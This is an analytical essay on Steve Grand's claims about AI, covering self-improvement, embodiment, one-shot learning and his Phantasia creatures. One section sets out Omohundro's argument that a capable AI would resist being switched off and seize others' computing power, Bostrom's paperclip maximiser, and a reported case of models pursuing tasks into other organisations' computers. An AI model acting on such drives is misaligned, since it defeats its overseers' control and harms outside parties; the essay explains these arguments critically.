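The moon argument applies only to reaching human level. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since around 2000, says that the kind of singularity he works on "has little to do with Moore's Law", the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. For him, the important thing is an AI's ability to rewrite itself. Vinge did not think hardware would be enough either. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, he expected that devising the software would be tricky and involve plenty of false starts, which is close to what Grand said.

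Grand's only objection to self-improvement itself was that the idea rested on "a false understanding of intelligence, or at least learning", and he didn't elaborate. He had told Salon that even Einstein took years to learn to tie his shoelaces, so he may have meant that learning needs experience, which takes time.

The usual reply is that time runs faster for a computer. In *What about the Singularity?*, the roboticist Benjamin Kuipers imagines researchers switching on a human-level AI that thinks a million times faster than a person and coming back 72 hours later. For the AI, more than 8,200 years have passed. Kuipers isn't especially worried, because he expects that it would have gone insane from boredom. Another objection is that thinking faster doesn't make a drug trial finish or a crop of wheat ripen any sooner, so a fast mind would spend most of those 8,200 years waiting for results.

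Mathematics doesn't have that problem, because a proof needs no laboratory and a program can check it. This is probably one reason AI has done so well there.

AI research falls between mathematics and farming. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research, but new ideas still have to be tested in training runs that take time and scarce chips. Measurements from programming suggest that speeding up one stage of a process doesn't speed up the whole process by the same amount. In a randomised trial by the evaluation group METR, experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025, though they believed AI had made them faster. The tools then improved a great deal. Work by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September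 2026), found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%.

These figures cover software in general, so they are an imperfect guide to AI laboratories. If research follows the same pattern, AI does help to build better AI, but each round of improvement helps less than the amount of code would suggest. Grand could therefore still be right about the speed. His blanket statement that he saw "no reason" to expect it is much harder to defend now that companies are using AI to develop its successors.

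### Lions, tigers and terribly nice robots

Grand had been dismissing fears of AI since at least 2002, when Salon asked him about the doomsayers. He said computers had no motivation to take over the world because they had no emotions and weren't intelligent. A machine with emotions would be one more species, not much different from lions, tigers and people. No newspaper, he argued, would ask whether a new kind of monkey discovered in Borneo was going to take over. He blamed science fiction writers for the idea that robots might, since a story called "Invasion of the Terribly Nice Intellectual Robot" wouldn't sell.

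Grand also said that people try to take over because they are miserable, have to do things they hate, and envy others. He thought designers could give a machine emotions that suited its job, so that it enjoyed the work and had nobody to envy. He pointed to the horse, an "intelligent car" that knew its own way home and avoided knocking people over.

Salon then asked whether such a machine could decide that it no longer liked its work. Grand said it would have to be able to, because anything really intelligent must be free, though no freer than people are. This weakens much of the reassurance, because designers can't rely on the contentment they gave a machine if it can change its mind about the job.

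Grand's comparison with monkeys doesn't help his argument much either. People have no fear of a new monkey because they are cleverer and have guns. A better comparison would be how the monkeys see people newly arrived in Borneo. Grand remarked in the same interview that humans had killed off large numbers of species, and humans mostly did this without hating any of them. YHouse quotes Stephen Hawking's version of this point, in which an anthill lies in the way of a flood and it is too bad for the ants.

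In 2007 Grand told Nason that warnings about machines enslaving people were "nothing but sensationalist nonsense". As humans get smarter, he said, they become more accepting of other people, races and species, and "Conquering and enslaving is what stupid people do." But Julius Caesar conquered and enslaved people, and he wasn't stupid. Grand might answer that he meant intelligence in a broader sense that includes sympathy, but then he can't assume that a machine that is good at planning or physics will be intelligent in that sense.

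He returned to the subject in his profile for How We Get To Next. The page is undated but appears to be from around the end of 2015, since it mentions a demonstration more than 18 months earlier, in April 2014, and a release expected in 2016. Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates had all recently expressed alarm about AI. Grand said that much of the fear was "unfounded nonsense", because it was based on the assumption that the automation now called AI would lead to "sentient, generally intelligent beings". He also reused his moon comparison to complain that the field's need to prove itself makes people celebrate whoever jumps a foot higher than everyone else.

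By then there was a serious argument that a machine could be dangerous without being sentient, emotional or cruel. Steve Omohundro set out an early version in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). A machine built only to win at chess can't win if someone switches it off, so if it is capable enough at planning, it has a reason to prevent that. More computing power would help it play better, so it also has a reason to acquire some, including other people's. Nobody has to program in a wish for survival or power, because both are useful for almost any goal.

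Nick Bostrom developed this in *Superintelligence* (2014), which Brundage (2015) summarises as covering the paths to machines that vastly exceed people in nearly every area, the dangers, and possible strategies. Bostrom added that intelligence and goals can vary independently. In his best-known example, a superintelligent machine whose goal is to make paperclips treats people as a source of useful atoms, even though it understands that they object. This directly answers Grand's line about stupid people, since on Bostrom's account a machine may never come to care about people, however intelligent it is.

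Grand understood emotion as a standard by which a creature measures how things turn out. This may not separate the two sides as much as he thought, because a chess program's goal is already a crude standard of that kind. His claim that computers have no motives then amounts to saying that they lack feelings, which Omohundro's chess player doesn't need.

Real systems may not behave like Omohundro's. The alignment researcher Steve Byrnes gives three reasons for expecting AI ruthless enough for the argument to apply in full, based on external competition, internal competition and training. He calls all three "directionally valid", which is much weaker than calling them proofs. In a 2010 article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build general AI himself, criticized what he called the "Scary Idea", the belief that advanced AI without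 a provably safe design would very probably end the human race. He returned to the question at length in a review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (Goertzel 2015). One can doubt that catastrophe is likely, as he does, without calling the whole subject nonsense.

Some evidence from real systems now bears on Grand's reassurance that machines without desires of their own would have no reason to do harm. In September 2026 Anthropic concluded, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, that its models had behaved in a misaligned way by recklessly pursuing their assigned tasks into other organisations' computers. People had set the tasks, and the incidents were a long way from conquest, but they show that an assigned task can be enough to lead a machine to do harm.

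He had even less patience with worries about misuse. When Salon raised military uses, he answered, "There are military applications for spoons," and said that bad people can do bad things with anything. That's true, but software that can break into computer networks makes its owner much more dangerous than a spoon does.

Grand's optimism would be more plausible if models became more considerate as they became more capable, without being trained to. Developers can't easily check this with the models they sell, because they train those models extensively to behave well. They would have to compare models of increasing ability that had never had such training, and see whether the more capable ones were more considerate towards people who got in the way of their goals.

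## The argument that intelligence needs a body (2015 to 2026)

Around 2015, Grand dismissed fears of AI by arguing that human thinking depends on more basic skills. He told How We Get To Next that thinking like a human being is "the very tip of a huge iceberg". Below it are skills such as walking, finding your way around, knowing what roughness is and why things fall over, and recognising your mother. He said the tip could not stay afloat without them, so anyone who wanted a general intelligence would have to begin with dumb artificial animals.

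Grand thought people were far too impressed by chess programs, and called playing chess "a trivial problem compared to sitting on a chair". His example of real intelligence was taking out the rubbish that day. The wind caught the empty boxes he was carrying, so he moved them from hand to hand until it blew them against his chest and he could throw them into the dumpster more easily.

Grand claimed that everyday skills are harder than chess and that abstract thought depends on them. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made the first claim in 1988. He wrote that computers could play draughts like an adult, but that it was very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He thought this was because evolution had worked on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years and on abstract reasoning only recently. The first claim has held up well. In 2025, AI reached gold-medal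 standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, while robots still had trouble with laundry.

The idea that abstract thought depends on everyday skills has done much worse. Large language models can write software and prove theorems without ever having walked or handled an object. Grand could reply that they got their everyday knowledge from the people who wrote their training text, who had bodies and knew that cups break when they fall. This is probably partly right, since people born blind learn a lot about colour from conversation, but only because sighted people talk about it. However, the reply would contradict his practical conclusion that AI makers have to start with artificial animals, because a machine could get that knowledge by reading instead.

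Walking can't be essential to human intelligence either. Some children with spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, never walk or crawl, and their intelligence is usually normal. But they see, hear and get other people to do things, so a mind might still have to act on the world in some way to develop.

### The shoelace test

Grand also said AI would be solved when a machine "that wasn't designed specifically for the task" could learn to tie its own shoelaces. The condition about design matters because engineering students at the University of California, Davis built a machine with only two motors that ties a shoe and does nothing else.

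Google DeepMind came much closer in 2024. In *ALOHA Unleashed*, Tony Zhao and colleagues describe a pair of general-purpose robot arms that learned to tie a bow on a shoe lying on a table. People first steered the arms through the job more than 5,000 times, and a neural network learned to imitate them. It succeeded in about 70% of trials when the shoe and laces started neatly arranged, and in about 40% when they didn't. The same arms and training method also worked for hanging up shirts, but that took more than 8,000 further demonstrations.

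Grand didn't say how much teaching he would allow. Giving a machine five thousand demonstrations of one job is quite close to designing it for that job, since without them the arms couldn't do anything useful with a lace. Children also need more than one demonstration to learn to tie a lace. Most manage at around five or six, after weeks of fumbling, but nobody has to guide their hands thousands of times.

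General-purpose robot models need fewer examples to learn a new task because they have already been trained on many others. Google DeepMind reported in March 2025 that its Gemini Robotics model could learn some short new tasks from as few as 100 demonstrations. A month later the company Physical Intelligence showed its π0.5 model tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. It made plenty of mistakes, and putting a plate in a sink is much easier than tying a bow. To pass Grand's test beyond dispute, such a model would have to learn to tie laces from a handful of demonstrations and some practice, with no lace-tying in its earlier training.

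### A "brain in a vat"

Grand went into much more detail on the Phantasia website's forum, probably in August 2025. He was replying to *Self organizing maps*, a thread started by a member called foggygoofball about how the creatures in Grand's current simulation learn. He wrote that most neural network researchers think in terms of a "brain in a vat" and ignore the body and its surroundings. He thought this was mostly because they were mathematicians, and he partly explained the mistakes of AI's founders the same way.

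Grand starts with what he calls the control problem, which is how an animal with slow nerves can control its body in a changing environment. His answer, as it was with Lucy, is prediction. He also suspects that consciousness arises from the need to predict, and that people consciously live inside a simulation of the world that their nervous systems generate.

Some neural network researchers had been working on much the same problem. In *DayDreamer* (2022), Philipp Wu and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley used a neural network to control a four-legged robot that started on its back. The network learned to predict the results of its actions and used those predictions to practise, and after about an hour the robot could stand up and walk. When the researchers began pushing it, it learned within ten minutes to withstand the pushes or roll back onto its feet. This is good evidence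 for Grand's view of prediction, but it makes his remark about the vat seem unfair to robotics researchers, though the remark fits developers of language models better.

### Nested servos

For Lucy, Grand had treated each map in the cortex as a servo. He now explains how servos work together by describing an aircraft's autopilot, in which each servo's output becomes the target for the servo below. He knew about autopilots from spending a few years on a robot glider.

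Suppose a plane is heading 30° east of north and the pilot sets the autopilot to fly due north. Grand gave no figures, so these are only illustrative:

| Servo | Target | Current state | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading | 0° (north) | 30° | Bank 25° to the left |
| Bank | 25° left | Level | Roll left at 5° a second |
| Roll rate | 5° a second, left | 0° a second | Set the ailerons to 10° |
| Aileron | 10° | 0° | Run the motor |

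Ailerons are the hinged flaps on the wings that make a plane roll. As the plane turns, the heading error shrinks, and so does the target bank. With 10° still to turn, the target might be only 10° of bank. If the plane is banked at 20° by then, the bank servo starts rolling it to the right, which brings the wings level as the nose comes round to north. Banking also makes the nose drop and the plane yaw, so other servos work the elevator and rudder throughout. Setting one new heading produces all these steps without anyone having written them out in order.

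An autopilot measures its heading with a compass. Grand asked what would happen if it had to work out the heading from simpler information. For example, if a plane was heading 30° and has turned left at 3° a second for four seconds, it must now be heading 18°. In a system like this, information flows up through the servos and becomes more abstract, while targets flow down and become more concrete. Grand thinks this is strikingly similar to the wiring of the cortex.

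In *Copypasta from an ongoing conversation about my brain model*, a thread from about the same time, he wrote that as far as he knew nobody had ever built a system like his, though he called the theory "just a hunch". But the theory has a close precedent in the work of William Powers, who argued in *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973) that an animal's behaviour comes from a hierarchy of feedback loops, in which each level sets the targets for the one below.

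### Two pins in a map

A brain can swivel an eye from one angle to another mostly by subtracting one number from the other. Relieving hunger is harder because it may take a long series of cooking steps, or a phone call to order pizza. Grand therefore gives each servo a two-dimensional map.

He explains the maps by imagining a giant room full of objects. Someone puts similar things next to each other, so that bicycles end up near cars and roller skates near bicycles. A new object then goes beside the things it most resembles, and what is true of them is probably true of it. Networks that arrange themselves like this are called self-organising maps, and the Finnish researcher Teuvo Kohonen developed the best-known kind. Grand believes that the first visual area of the cortex is such a map, organised by position and then by the angle of edges, with the angles arranged in little whorls. Neuroscientists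 have found whorls like these in cats and monkeys, but mice and rats see without them, so a brain doesn't need this exact arrangement to see.

Each of Grand's maps marks the current state, which he calls yin, and the desired state, which he calls yang. The map's affect layer records how the creature has tended to feel in each state on the map, which Grand compares to contour lines. The map is meant to find a route that brings yin and yang together.

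The servo at the top has a permanent target of feeling fed, warm, safe and socially satisfied. When the creature is hungry, a lower map might get "eating" as its target. Eating requires being next to food, so that becomes the target for a map of nearby space, and so on down to the muscles. The same connections also work upward, so the pattern of states in the lower maps shows which state the higher map is in. If a map can't reach its target directly, it sends down a series of intermediate targets. A map can also generate its own goal when its affect layer strongly favours some state, and this goal sometimes overrides the target from above.

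Ideally, every patch of one map would connect to every patch of the next. Grand says this would take a supercomputer, so his model sends only the position, height and sharpness of the peak of activity, which he hoped would be enough. In 2007 he had said that computing power wasn't what held AI back, but a lack of it has evidently limited his own model a little.

### Learning from one example

Grand complains that most neural networks have to see thousands or millions of labelled cats and dogs before they learn very much. A child who has just learned the word "dog" may point at the first cat it sees and say "dog!", but it tends to make that mistake only once. In his view, animals have to learn this way because it is "better to be wrong than dead". It is hard to make a network that learns fast without forgetting just as fast or getting stuck with a hasty conclusion.

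In most networks the connections stay where they are and only their strengths change. Grand's neurons have inputs that move, which he calls feelers. Each neuron has one feeler in every map directly below it, and the closer a feeler is to the activity in that map, the more signal it picks up. When a new pattern arrives:

1. Each neuron responds according to how well its feelers already match the pattern.
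2. Every neuron that is still free to change moves its feelers towards the pattern, and the best matches move fastest.
3. The program repeats the pattern until one neuron matches it almost perfectly and fires very strongly.
4. That neuron locks, which protects what it has learned.
5. The other neurons stay free but are now somewhat closer to the pattern, so similar patterns tend to end up near each other on the map.

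Grand says all this takes a few milliseconds and a single trial. It is a neat way to prevent forgetting, but he doesn't explain how a creature corrects a mistake once the neuron has locked.

Storing one pattern is also easier than recognising new examples of it. A camera can store a cat in one exposure, but recognising the next cat, which is a different colour and half hidden behind a sofa, is much harder. Grand's creatures get a great deal of help with recognition, because each object reaches their brains as five numbers between −1 and +1. The first stands for the basic kind of object, such as a plant, an animal or furniture. Grand calls the other four earth, air, fire and water, and a spiky plant might have a high value for fire. The creatures don't know what the numbers mean, but he gives similar objects similar numbers, so a creature that knows a few plants can guess whether an unfamiliar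 one is poisonous.

This is a more sophisticated version of the norn's ready-made carrot, eighteen years after Grand told Nason how many problems that shortcut avoids. Grand says nobody needs to see a million cats, "unlike today's so-called AI", but admits in the same sentence that he doesn't have good answers yet. On the second page of the maps thread, foggygoofball quotes an old note in which Grand says he is "cheating anyway" by giving the creatures the compass bearings of landmarks, though the current version may work differently. The creatures do have to work some things out for themselves. Their brains turn the positions of moving things on their retinas into a stable map of nearby space, and they walk using simulated muscles in a physics engine.

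Children have help too, from earlier experience. By its second birthday a child has spent perhaps 8,000 waking hours looking at things, so it knows a lot about furry moving objects before anyone names one. *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Wai Keen Vong and colleagues, 2024) describes a network trained on 61 hours of video and speech from a camera on one child's head. Given a word, the network could pick the right picture out of four about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A toddler would do far better, but the network needed far fewer examples than millions of labelled pictures of cats. Grand could fairly point out that the child had decided where to look.

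### From Grandroids to Phantasia

Grand has been trying since 2011 to show that his approach works. That year he raised more than $50,000 on Kickstarter for a project called Grandroids, promising backers "real alien life forms" that would live on their computers. By the time of the 2015 profile, the creatures could hunt small hopping animals called throgs, remember where they had last seen some, and plan a route there. He hoped to release a commercial product in 2016.

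That didn't happen. In September 2024 Grand renamed the project Phantasia and opened it to the public, but he writes in *Φαντασία* that it "isn't a finished game by any means". The newest version in his list of posts from April 2026 is build 0.1.0. In *Hello, I'm back!*, apparently from autumn 2025, he said the last build had a weak reception because its animations were rough. Early in 2026 he wrote in *Er, unexpected snag!* that there was "still no new build" and that he was in hospital awaiting heart surgery. By about April he was trying to return to work "very gently", and in July he was still offering downloads to paying members.

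The delays are weak evidence about the theory, because Grand works alone with almost no income, and his creatures start falling over again whenever the makers of his game engine change its physics. But he judges an idea right if the machine works, and so far he claims only that his ideas "half work". A fair test would give a conventional neural network the same simulated body, the same five numbers for each object and the same few trials as Grand's creatures, and compare how fast they learned.

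### Learners without bodies

Grand doesn't discuss large language models by name in any of these posts. In 2025 he mentioned that Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant built on such models, had done something "slightly troubling" to him, but he put off explaining what. The comment that ChatGPT is "barely more sophisticated than Eliza", a 1960s chatbot, came from foggygoofball. In another thread, *Johnjoe (Joejohn?) Mcfadden and CEMI email exchange circa 2014 on machineslikeus.com*, Grand cheered a member who had called autonomous vehicles "a deeply terrible idea". His own objections were that there are better ways to make transport safer and that the people promoting these vehicles have ulterior motives, not that machines can't drive. Applying his views on bodies and examples to language models is therefore an inference, though an easy one to draw.

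Grand is right that training a language model takes a great many examples. Models take in trillions of words, whereas a child of thirteen has heard something like 100 million. After training, however, a model can often pick up a new task from one or two examples in its prompt. Someone can make up a word, use it once and get back sensible new sentences that use it. The model's connection strengths don't change, so the word is lost by the next conversation unless the software saves a note and supplies it again. Grand's locked neuron would keep the word. Developers can train new material into the network, but this usually takes more examples and can damage what the model has already learned, which is the problem Grand described.

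The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 is a more direct test of fast learning. It consists of small game-like worlds without instructions, so a player has to work out the controls and the goal by acting. Scores depend on how many actions a player needs compared with people. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve every world and the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to results Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

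In March this looked like excellent evidence for Grand, but by November it counted against him, because the models had learned how unfamiliar worlds worked by acting in them. Grand could reasonably argue that controlling something in a game is a simple kind of embodiment, since his own creatures live in a game, but the models had learned without muscles, hunger or a childhood.

AI models are still weaker at seeing. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, November 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy, developed from ones that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text.

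This is roughly what one would expect from Grand's iceberg, with the mistakes mostly in the part under the water. Still, a test built from known failures exaggerates the models' weak spots, and better training on images might fix them without giving the models a body.

The best evidence that a body would help comes from an experiment on kittens that Richard Held and Alan Hein reported in 1963. One kitten walked around inside a striped drum while its movements carried a second kitten in a basket, so that both saw much the same things. The kittens that walked learned to use their eyes normally. The kittens that were carried didn't blink when something came towards them or avoid a steep drop, though they caught up after a couple of days of running about freely. Researchers could try the same thing with two neural networks by letting one control a robot's camera and hands, giving the other only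 the recordings, and then testing both on the visual questions.
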